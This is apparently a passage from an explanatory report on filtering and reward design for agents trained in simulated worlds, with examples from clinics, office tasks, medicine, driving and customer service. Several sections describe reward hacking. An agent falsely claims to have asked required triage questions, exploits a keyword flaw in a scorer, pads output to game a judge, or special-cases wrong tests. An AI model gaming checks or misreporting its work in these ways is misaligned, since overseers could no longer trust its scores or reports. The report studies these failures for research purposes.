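Broken tasks raise the share of wrong calls in a filtered set even if the filter stays the same. If half of the clinic's cards were impossible, perhaps because the simulated caller never reveals the decisive symptom whatever the agent asks, the share of right calls before filtering might fall from 20% to 10%. The filter would then keep 900 right calls and 900 wrong ones, and the share of right calls in the training set would drop from 69% to 50%.

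Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on reinforcement learning by training a small model with parts of their system removed. The full version succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on websites it had not trained on:

| Version | Tasks that can be completed | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| No checks on changes to the database | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| No reward for partial progress | 94.8% | 42.6% |
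| No check that tasks can be completed | 75.6% | 38.5% |

Removing the check on the tasks did the most damage, presumably because the agent gets a failing score on an impossible task whatever it does. The most common faults, such as placeholder text, often did little harm, while rarer ones, such as a missing submit button, did far more. Counting a simulator's faults is therefore a poor way to judge its quality.

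The table also shows the value of partial credit. For the mouse, the agent gets credit for finding the right product, for getting it into the cart, for filling in a valid form and for placing the order. The reward for each step is

r = [task completed] + 0.5 × (change in progress) − 0.2 × [invalid change attempted] − 0.01

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The formula rewards the change in progress, so an agent can't collect points by repeatedly adding the mouse to the cart and taking it out again. The points it gains by adding the mouse are lost when it removes it.

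All four success rates were measured on simulated websites built in the same way as the training sites. But the advantage carried over to WebShop, a simulated shop from another research group, where the full version succeeded on 43.8% of tasks, compared with 29.6% for an agent trained on the unrepaired websites.

### Two filters in Cowork-Gym

In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Alibaba uses for office work. They generated 64,888 simulated tasks, most of which require the agent to read, edit or create files. The simulated user can change the files while the agent is working, for example by replacing a table after the agent has analysed it. For each task, one AI agent builds the workspace and another writes the checks. A third runs the checks on a correct solution, an incomplete one, a malformed one and an untouched workspace, and sends the task back for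 repair if the checks don't distinguish between these cases.

A trajectory must meet three conditions to pass the filter. The log must be complete and free of leaked private information, such as the simulated user's secret notes. The result must pass a combination of exact checks and an automated judge. The agent's claims must also match what happened, so an agent that reports a finished budget when the file is unchanged should fail. Errors are acceptable if the agent recovered from them, which is sensible because agents also need to learn how to recover. Of 77,729 trajectories, 24,732 (32%) passed.

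The 32% pass rate alone doesn't show how many of the kept trajectories are good. At that rate, if 90% of good trajectories and 10% of bad ones passed, about 77% of the kept set is good. If 20% of bad ones passed instead, only about 48% is. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that larger human audits are needed to find out how often their checks wrongly accept or reject trajectories.

They then selected a second time, by how useful each trajectory was likely to be to the student, meaning the model in training. One of their measures is how surprising the student would find the recorded steps:

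NLL = −(1/n) Σ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

Here yₜ is a word or part of a word that the agent wrote, hₜ is everything before it, π is the probability that the student gives to yₜ, and n is the number of these pieces. A piece with a probability of 90% adds 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. Zou and colleagues sorted the trajectories into groups of similar length and kept the middle 70% of each group. This removes the trajectories that the student could almost have produced itself and those furthest from anything it would produce. They also tried a second measure that favours steps to which the student gives a low probability but which still rank among its likelier options.

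The selection left 17,312 trajectories, and training on this smaller set gave clearly better results in some tests. On PawBench, a set of office tasks, the middle-sized student passed 39.1% of tasks both before any training and after training on the larger set. It passed 43.0% when trajectories were selected by the first measure of usefulness and 43.9% when they were selected by the second. The smallest student's score on another set of tasks, ClawMark, stayed at 0.33 with the larger set and rose to 0.40 with either measure. On a third set, ClawEval, selecting by the first measure improved scores by less than 0.006, which could easily be noise, and selecting by the second made them slightly worse for two of the three students.

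So a trajectory can be correct and still teach a given model very little. But the comparison doesn't show how much the first filter contributed, because both sets contained only trajectories that had passed it.

Zou and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning on 2,873 tasks, multiplying the scores from the exact checks and the judge instead of averaging them. With equal weights, the reward is the square root of s × c, where s is the score from the checks and c is the judge's score. An agent that gets 1 from the checks and 0.25 from the judge receives 0.5, while an average would give it 0.63. If either score is zero, the reward is zero, so an agent can't make up for a missing file with a persuasive message, or the other way round. After both stages, the three students' average scores across six sets of tasks were 4.1 to 8.7 points higher than before, so the filter was useful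 despite being imperfect.

### Errors that always pass

The clinic calculation assumed that every wrong call has the same 10% chance of passing, but real scoring errors aren't spread so evenly. Suppose that in 1% of calls the agent skips the questions about onset, spread, breathing and medicines, guesses the right level of urgency, and ends by stating that it asked them all. The judge gives all four points based on this statement, so these calls always pass.

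Now repeat the loop, and assume that each new model's calls have exactly the same mix as the set it trained on. In every round, the filter keeps 90% of the right calls, all of the calls with the false statement and 10% of the other wrong calls:

| Rounds of training | Right | False statement | Other wrong calls | Calls that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 79.0% | 26.9% |
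| 1 | 66.9% | 3.7% | 29.4% | 66.9% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 29.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| 29 | 48.5% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 95.1% |

The loop works very well for three rounds. After that, the ordinary mistakes are nearly gone, and the frequency of the false statement relative to the right calls grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round. The false statement becomes more common than the right calls after 29 rounds, when 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.01. The pass rate keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the agent was still improving.

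This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The agent in the example doesn't have to intend it. The false statement spreads because it passes more often than honest work does.

The false statement becomes more common relative to right calls only because the filter wrongly rejects some of those calls. If the filter passed only half of the right calls, the false statement would outnumber them after five rounds. A strict filter is therefore a good choice for a single round, but over repeated rounds it can speed up the spread of any error it always misses.

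This calculation is simplified. Few developers would run 29 rounds, and a model that learned to guess would also get some urgencies wrong, which the exact check would catch. But the filter's error rates may not stay constant as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, working without stored answers, that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

Filtering makes such errors easier for people to find. The false statement appears in 1% of the original calls but in 3.7% of those kept after the first round. A nurse who read 100 randomly chosen kept calls would have a 98% chance of reading at least one that contained it, though she would still have to notice that the agent had never asked the questions.

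### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

Most research on scoring errors concerns reinforcement learning, where scoring a correct call as wrong makes the agent less likely to repeat it. A filter that makes the same mistake only discards the call.

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular phrase. If errors are random and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score at the clinic is 0.9 for a right call and 0.1 for a wrong one. GRPO compares attempts with their group's average, so only the gap t − f matters, which is 0.8 here. In theory, the agent still learns the right thing, at about 80% of the usual speed. It would learn nothing if the gap were zero, and the wrong thing if the gap were negative. Reinforcement learning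 therefore needs t > f, as the filter does.

Models can tolerate many random scoring errors. In one study from the survey, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions, and the model's accuracy in mathematics still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the scores were correct. But a different model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which the theory doesn't predict.

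A systematic error is more dangerous because the agent can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with deliberately flawed scoring rules. One rule accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that training with this rule left a model with 0.6% correct answers, compared with 85.6% under correct scoring. When the flaw worked 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it. This fits the clinic example, where a false statement that fooled the judge half the time would become less common relative to correct calls, which pass 90% of the time.

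Undamaged judges also have such flaws. One scored phrases that usually introduce careful reasoning too highly, and by the end of training 94% of the agent's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:".

GRPO can also give a lot of weight to a single mistake. It computes the push that each attempt receives as

A = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent gets all eight attempts at a difficult card wrong, but one passes by mistake. The group average is 0.125, and the mistaken pass gets a push of +2.6. On an easy card where seven of eight attempts pass, each pass gets only +0.4. The mistaken pass therefore has seven times the influence of a correct pass on the easy card.

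With filtering, the training set is fixed before training begins, so the agent can't discover new flaws in the scoring while it trains, and the developer can inspect what it will learn from. But developers often use filtering and reinforcement learning in sequence, as in Cowork-Gym, and errors can carry over from one to the other. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned six models on trajectories of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two began to hack within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the fine-tuning data by real success instead of by the flawed score prevented this.

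The research is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that train a model and examine scoring errors in long tasks that use tools, which are the kind of task simulated trajectories are supposed to teach.

### When every kept answer is right

Even a filter that makes no mistakes may not be enough. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment with programming problems that each came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

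They first told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They generated ten answers to each problem, kept only the honest ones and checked these by hand, removing two or three cheating answers that the automated judge had missed, which left 146. Then they trained the same model on these answers without the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before training. When they left the instruction in the training data, cheating went down.

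The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. The answers were honest, but half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, and a third stated an intention to pass them. In one case the model considered a workaround for the wrong test, then decided to "initially implement the correct logic first". Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model may have learned to think about passing tests and then sometimes acted on it.

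A second possibility is that the training data carried a hidden trace of the instruction that only the same model could pick up. The researchers tested this by training other OpenAI models on the same 146 answers. GPT-4o also hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot, hacked less, but still more than they did after training that kept the instruction. A hidden trace therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training a model on the answers without the reasoning would have been a more direct test, but the researchers did not do this.

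The result comes from a small experiment on one kind of programming problem, and *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* states that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But developers have a reason to give an agent extra instructions while it generates training data and remove them afterwards, because this teaches the model to do well without them. The clinic's developer might tell the agent to make sure it gets the points for all four questions. If the agent's reasoning then mentions points, the filter would catch this only if it read the reasoning as well as the call.

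## What judgments does a reward function contain, and who has checked them?

A judge that applied its criteria without a single mistake could still keep the wrong calls, because somebody had to choose the criteria. The clinic's scoring rule is short, but the developer made at least six choices in writing it:

| Choice | The clinic's answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | The urgency on the case card | The urgency most nurses on a panel would choose |
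| What to score | Urgency and four questions | Also whether the caller understood the advice |
| Weights | 6 points for urgency, 1 for each question | 3 points for the question about breathing |
| Threshold | 8 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 for emergencies |
| Penalties | None | 5 points off for false reassurance |
| Who or what grades | Code and a language model | A nurse, for calls near the threshold |

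Evidence could settle some of these judgments. A study of what happened to past callers would show whether a question about breathing helps to tell a heart attack from indigestion. The developer could also train one agent with a threshold of 8 and another with 9 and see which does better, but would again have to define "better".

Research can estimate how many people each policy would harm, but it can't determine how many unnecessary ambulances the clinic should send to avoid missing one heart attack. Someone responsible for the clinic's care, such as its medical director, should make that choice, rather than whoever writes the scoring code.

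Some choices look factual but contain a value judgment. Suppose 100 callers complain of indigestion and answer every question in the same way, and 10 of them are having heart attacks. The 10% is a fact. Whether a 10% risk justifies an ambulance depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If M is the harm of a missed emergency, F the harm of an unnecessary ambulance and p the chance of an emergency, sending the ambulance is better when

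pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed heart attack is as bad as 99 unnecessary ambulances, the agent should send an ambulance whenever the risk is above 1%. But the clinic's rule takes away 6 points for either mistake, as if M and F were equal, which puts the cut-off at 50%. An agent that classes all 100 callers as routine earns 540 points for urgency, while one that classes them all as emergencies earns 60. Reinforcement learning with this rule would push the agent towards giving ten people with heart attacks a routine appointment. Nobody at the clinic decided on this result, which follows from using the same number of points for both mistakes.

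A developer without the records will find it harder to get the facts than the value judgments. The 10% has to come from the records or from published research on similar callers, but the medical director can decide how to weigh the two mistakes without listening to any recordings.

### Rewards that approve of crashing

Some published reward functions for self-driving cars have the same flaw. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the scores for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score.

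The remaining two ranked these trips correctly but failed a harder test, which asks how often a car can crash before it would score better by staying parked. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an invented example that shows how this works. A successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. If the car succeeds with probability p, driving and staying parked are equal when

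10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one trip in seven should still set off. To allow no more than one crash in 100,000 trips, a crash would have to cost about a million points.

None of the nine published rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American teenager, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard hardly applies.)

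One argument for a small crash penalty is that an agent that drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a more competent agent, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value. The low penalty would then be a temporary training aid, separate from the definition of good driving.

These flaws may have survived because of how the teams worked. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. A reward tuned this way suits the agent and amount of training the team tried, but its effect on a stronger agent is unknown.

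At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues summarise the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The clinic's four questions go against this advice, because the agent gets points for asking about breathing whether or not the answer matters. Still, a reason to keep them is that they reduce what the agent gains by guessing the urgency.

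### What ResidencyRL pays for

Only one of the ten driving publications fully described its reward and the related settings. ResidencyRL, Google's project to train a medical agent on simulated patients, is much more open. Liévin and colleagues publish the weights, the definitions of the scores and the penalties, so outsiders can check what the reward implies. The formula is

R = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 intake + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

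Management covers the treatment plan, including how urgently the patient needs care. Intake is how thoroughly the agent asks about symptoms, medicines and lifestyle. Communication includes building trust and responding to emotions. Documentation is the quality of the clinical note, and style is mainly whether the questions sound natural. An automated judge gives 26 marks, nearly all from 1 to 5. A program rescales each mark s to 0–1 using (s − 1)/4, then takes a weighted average within each of the six parts.

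The weights and penalties together show how much each thing can change the score:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis goes from worst to best | +0.67 |
| Whole management plan goes from worst to best | +1.00 |
| Urgency alone goes from worst to best | +0.20 |
| Natural questioning goes from worst to best | +0.17 |
| Conversation lasts 40 turns instead of fewer than 30 | −1.00 |
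| Agent invents clinical information | −2.00 |
| Agent tells the patient the plan meant for clinicians | −2.00 |
| Agent recommends a harmful drug or action | −3.00 |

Before penalties, raising both documentation and style from worst to best exactly offsets a diagnosis that falls from best to worst. From the 37th turn onwards, the penalty for a long conversation exceeds the most the agent can earn directly for the diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues include this penalty because without it the agent works through every possible symptom instead of following a hypothesis. But the formula also sets how many minutes of a patient's time a better diagnosis is worth, which is a value judgment.

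Urgency makes up 60% of the clinic's score but only about 7% of ResidencyRL's. Its real influence in ResidencyRL is probably larger, because a wrong urgency rating should also lower the marks for the plan's safety and overall quality. If all three fall from best to worst, the agent loses 0.7. Knox and colleagues warn against such overlap because it obscures how much an outcome counts. The penalty also depends on the type of case. In the cases designed to provoke dangerous mistakes, about 2% of the training mix, the agent loses 3 points for rating the urgency too low. Ordinary cases have no such penalty, though the judge can deduct 1 point for an unlisted safety problem.

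The total penalty is capped at 3 points. An agent that recommends a harmful drug already loses all 3, so it loses no more points if it also invents part of the patient's history.

ResidencyRL's reward penalizes the agent for telling the patient the plan, which makes sense if a clinician is about to take over. In the case of Wendi, the patient with swollen lips, the agent recommends emergency care and stopping her blood-pressure drug immediately in its notes, but tells her only that a provider will be with her shortly. On the clinic's telephone line, no clinician is about to take over, and the man with "indigestion" could die if the agent withheld such a plan from him. A developer who used the same reward for the clinic would be relying on an assumption that doesn't hold there.

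### Two calls and two sets of weights

The weights can decide which of two calls an agent learns from. Suppose call A has a perfect diagnosis and is mediocre in every other way, while call B has a poor diagnosis, a good plan and perfect marks for everything else. Neither has any penalties:

| | Call A | Call B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 0.25 |
| Management | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Each of the other four parts | 0.5 | 1 |
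| Score with ResidencyRL's weights | 1.83 | 2.25 |
| Score with 5/9 for diagnosis, 2/9 for management and 0.5/9 for each other part | 2.33 | 1.58 |

A filter with a threshold of 2 would keep only B with the first set of weights and only A with the second.

Which call the filter should keep may depend on the illness. If the agent in call B mistook a heart attack for gallstones but sent the man straight to hospital, the mistake may hardly matter to him, and B is the better call. A may be better if the right treatment depends on the exact disease, so the best weights may differ too. When Liévin and colleagues tested the agent on cancer cases, they used different criteria, with 25% for clinical accuracy, 20% for safety and triage, and no separate marks for responding to emotions.

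The stated aim of the training weights is to prioritize management and diagnosis. This is sensible, but both sets of weights in the table achieve it, so it can't be the reason for choosing one over the other.

The written weight of each part also differs from its influence in training. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that ResidencyRL uses, compares attempts at the same case, so a part on which all attempts get the same mark has no influence, however large its weight. Documentation reached its ceiling almost immediately, so for this agent a better note would rarely have made up for a worse diagnosis. Intake had the lowest marks at the start and improved fastest, so it probably had more influence early on than its weight of one ninth suggests.

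### What did the clinicians confirm?

The grader is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote and checked the cases. The simulated patient and the agent both come from a related Gemini model. If these models share a mistaken belief, for example about how heart attacks feel to women, the case, the patient's answers and the grade may all reflect it. Liévin and colleagues divide the grading among eight requests so that, for example, a warm tone doesn't raise the mark for drug doses. This should make the marks more accurate, but the grader still isn't independent.

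The criteria have a basis outside Gemini. Those for diagnosis, communication and documentation draw on scales from earlier medical research. Liévin and colleagues built the management criteria on a framework from their previous work and developed the intake and style criteria themselves. A validated scale for clinical notes supports ranking a note that scores 5 above one that scores 3, but it does not justify giving the note half as much weight as the diagnosis.

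The best evidence for the reward as a whole comes from board-certified physicians who compared pairs of simulated consultations, one by the trained agent and one by the untrained model it started from, without knowing which was which. Both agents ran inside a system that Google's experts had tuned for the untrained model. The physicians preferred the trained agent overall in 85 of 97 cases (87.6%) and the untrained one in 10, with two ties. They preferred the trained agent's questioning in 90.7% of cases, its management plan in 75.3% and its diagnosis in 66.0%. On safety, they saw no difference in most cases, but preferred the trained agent in 42.3% and the untrained one in 3.1%.

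The blinded physicians' preference for the trained agent is strong evidence that the reward pushed it in a useful direction. An agent that had only learned to exploit the automated judge would be unlikely to win them over so often. But the comparison tests the training as a whole, not the reward weights alone. An agent trained with a weight of 5/9 on diagnosis might have beaten the untrained model by as much or more. The physicians' clearest preference was for more complete questioning, which many different rewards would encourage. They also read conversations with simulated patients, so they could judge whether the care looked right but not whether anybody got better.

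Liévin and colleagues also compared the physicians' preferences with scores from an automated judge, which used criteria written for each test case rather than the training reward. The judge scored the trained agent higher by a median of 0.61 on a five-point scale in the 85 cases where physicians preferred that agent, and by a median of 0.31 in the other 12. The scores therefore carried some information about the physicians' preferences but favoured the trained agent even where the physicians did not. Liévin and colleagues suspect this is because the agent had trained on similar scores.

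In one case, a 64-year-old man had twice had trouble speaking that morning, a warning sign of a stroke. The untrained agent ended the conversation after five exchanges and then invented a medical history for its note. The trained agent asked about his risk factors for around ten turns before sending him to hospital. A physician preferred the trained agent's work, but asked whether it is better in such an emergency to take a history or to send the patient to hospital at once. Evidence on how delay affects strokes would help to answer this, as would knowing whether the hospital uses the history. The project's own rules give some support to both answers. The training reward gives a ninth of its weight to intake, while a judge in the later test gives full marks for management to an agent that recognizes an emergency and refers the patient immediately, however short the conversation.

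### Copying the hospital's decisions

A developer can also take the standard of good care from the records. Qiu and colleagues did this for DiagAgent, the agent they trained in their simulator of hospital test results. Its reward is

R = r_diag + 0.5 × r_exam + r_turn

The agent gets 1 for the right diagnosis and 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns. The middle term rewards it for ordering the same tests as the hospital's doctors:

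r_exam = 2 × (tests on both lists) / (tests the agent ordered + tests on the reference list)

Suppose the reference list for a patient with appendicitis contains a blood count, a urine test and a CT scan. An agent that orders exactly these tests and makes the right diagnosis scores 1.6. Another agent makes the same diagnosis from a blood count and an ultrasound. Only the blood count is on the list, so r_exam is 2 × 1/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and the agent's total is 1.3. Using ultrasound spared the patient a dose of radiation but lowered the score because the hospital had used a CT scan.

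This reward treats the recorded practice as correct. Doctors sometimes order a test out of habit or to protect themselves from a lawsuit, and sometimes they miss one that would have helped. An agent that learns to match their orders learns these faults along with their skill. Still, their orders are a better standard than a language model's opinion in one respect, because the doctors were responsible for a real patient.

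A language model, DeepSeek-v3, still drew up each reference list by selecting the recorded tests that were most informative about the final diagnosis and leaving out routine ones. The doctors didn't know the diagnosis when they ordered the tests, and they may have had good reason to rule out something more dangerous. If DeepSeek-v3 left a test ordered for that reason off the list, an agent that orders it loses points for being careful.

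Qiu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 0.5 and 1 for engineering reasons, to suit the sizes of the three terms and keep training stable, but the weights have medical consequences. For example, a correct diagnosis with none of the listed tests scores 1.1, while a wrong diagnosis with all of them scores 0.6.

Doctors had a much larger role in testing the finished DiagAgent. Two physicians wrote criteria for each case, a third reviewed them, and a fourth weighted each criterion from 0 to 10. This produced 3,318 criteria for 399 cases. At the same rate, the 15,324 training cases would need about 127,000 criteria, which may be why the physicians worked only on the test. DiagAgent's reward also requires a real record behind every training case, so developers without access to such records can't use it.

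### Asking experts to rank whole calls

A nurse may find it hard to say whether urgency should be worth 6 points or 7. It is usually easier for her to say which of two calls she would rather her own father had received. Muslimani and colleagues use such comparisons to check a reward with what they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank oppositely. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's scores, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the result unchanged, which is useful because this scaling doesn't affect what the reward favours.

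Say a nurse ranks four attempts at the heart attack card:

| Nurse's ranking | What the agent did | Score | Score with 2 points off for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked three of the questions and sent an ambulance | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Did the same, but brusquely | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Asked all four, discussed his diet for ten minutes, then sent an ambulance | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | Asked all four and booked a routine appointment | 4 | 4 |

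The four calls make six pairs. The original rule agrees with the nurse on three and disagrees on two, and the first two calls are tied, so σ = 1/√30, or 0.18. Because σ is low, the developer looks for the fault and finds it in the third call, where the rule ignores delay. When the developer deducts 2 points for delay, the rule agrees with the nurse on five pairs and σ rises to 0.91. The nurse ranked only simulated calls, so the developer did not need the restricted recordings.

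Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in a small study of 11 people who work on reinforcement learning. The participants had to choose between reward functions for a single simulated world in which practitioners had previously struggled to design good rewards. Their rate of choosing a reward that produced a capable agent was 41% higher with the coefficient, and nine of the 11 preferred to have it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applies the coefficient to a racing game, found that it predicted which rewards would produce the preferred agents only when there were enough comparisons. Its main experiments collected at most 40 comparisons, probably too few for the coefficient to help much. A nurse's ranking of four calls can reveal a fault in a reward, but it can't show that the reward has no others.

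Rankings can also replace some of the guesswork in setting the weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning a reward by hand to learning one. The coefficient can measure how well a reward agrees with each person's ranking, but somebody still has to choose the experts whose rankings should count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and local residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. At the clinic, false alarms burden the ambulance service, and its managers might rank the calls differently from the nurse.

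### Changing the weights and recording the reasons

An easier check is to score the same trajectories again with different weights, which requires no new simulation or grading if the developer has stored the separate marks. If the weight of diagnosis rises while the other five parts keep their relative proportions, call B scores higher than call A until diagnosis reaches about 34% of the total, and A scores higher above that. ResidencyRL sets the weight of diagnosis at 22%.

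The developer can do this for the whole set and count how many trajectories enter or leave it. If few do, perhaps because calls with good diagnoses tend to be good in other ways, the weights aren't worth a long argument. If many do, those are the calls to show the experts. However, the check can't reveal anything about an outcome that nobody marked, such as the delay in the nurse's third call.

Knox and colleagues also advise researchers to publish the complete reward and explain it, partly because writing the explanation may expose problems. For a value judgment, the reader also needs to know who made it. ResidencyRL's formula is public, but Liévin and colleagues don't report who decided that disclosing a plan is as bad as inventing a medical history, or whether any patients had a say. The clinic could publish an entry for each choice. An entry might record that the medical director, after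 consulting the ambulance service, decided to count a missed emergency as equal to 99 unnecessary ambulances, and that she will review the figure after six months. A clinic with fewer ambulances could then see which number it needs to change.

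## How far do simulated worlds differ from real ones, and what does the difference cost?

Even if everyone at the clinic accepted the reward function, the agent would still earn its points by talking to simulated callers. If real callers behave differently, a high score may be a poor predictor of how well the agent handles real calls. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap, a term that covers both the difference between simulation and reality and the loss of performance it causes. To measure it, researchers need to give the same agent the same tasks with both simulated and real people. Two research groups have done this for customer service.

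### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, the forerunner of the TAU-2 suite. τ-bench has 115 tasks set at a retailer and 50 at an airline, and each gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program scores the run 1 if the company's database ends up as it should and 0 otherwise.

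Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers instead, and collected three conversations per task, 495 in all. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations but would see about 36 with people.

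The conversations suggest why. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the same customer in full sentences, confirmed the item, order and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

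29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About 15% of people's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o changed its request in 19.1% of messages, and people did so in 8.4%. In one airline task, the agent told GPT-4o that a booking didn't match the trip it had described. GPT-4o apologized but still asked the agent to add three bags to that booking. The human participant in the same task typed "Wrong reservation" twice.

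Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For polite words, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Averaging these scores within four areas gives D₁ for style, D₂ for how customers share information, D₃ for how they clarify things and D₄ for how they react to errors. The index is then

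USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, after sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

Comparing one batch of people with another gave an index of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. ResidencyRL uses another recent Gemini model to simulate patients, although the detailed instructions and self-checks in ResidencyRL may make them more realistic.

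The index isn't a percentage of realism. Giving its six parts equal weight is a judgment, just like choosing the weights in a reward function. One of its measures of style is how often customers use dashes, and an agent could probably learn to handle refunds well from customers who use too many. The difference in success rates is more worrying.

### When customers disagree with the score

The survey also made it possible to compare τ-bench's automatic scores with people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the failing runs (those that scored 0) to be successful. They judged 67% of the passing runs (those that scored 1) to be successful and the other 33% to have failed or only partly succeeded. Keeping only the passing runs would therefore not have raised the share that people considered successful.

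The automatic score still has some value, because a customer can't see the database and may believe that a refund went through when the agent sent it to the wrong card. Some of the 33% may also be runs in which the agent rightly refused a request, because the survey option for that case began with "No". But the automatic score is sometimes wrong too. Zhou and colleagues point out that later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

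GPT-5.1's survey answers were no substitute for the customers' opinions. The model overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and slightly underrated how often the agent completed the task.

The study has other limits. Its participants were role-playing, so they lost nothing if, for example, they failed to return an imaginary air purifier. They all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. An automated judge also discarded conversations in which participants had played their part badly. Real customers go through no such screening, so the true gap may be larger.

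### Which people does a simulator resemble?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent, and recruited about 40 people for most groups. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34.

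The researchers first ran each task five times with a simulated customer and then chose three tasks for each possible result, from no successes to five. The agent's average success with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With people it varied:

| Group | Agent's success | Average gap from simulated customers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
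| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% was about right for speakers of Standard American English but 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who saw only the simulated average would miss this difference. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but race and dialect coincided in the sample, so the study can't separate their effects. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

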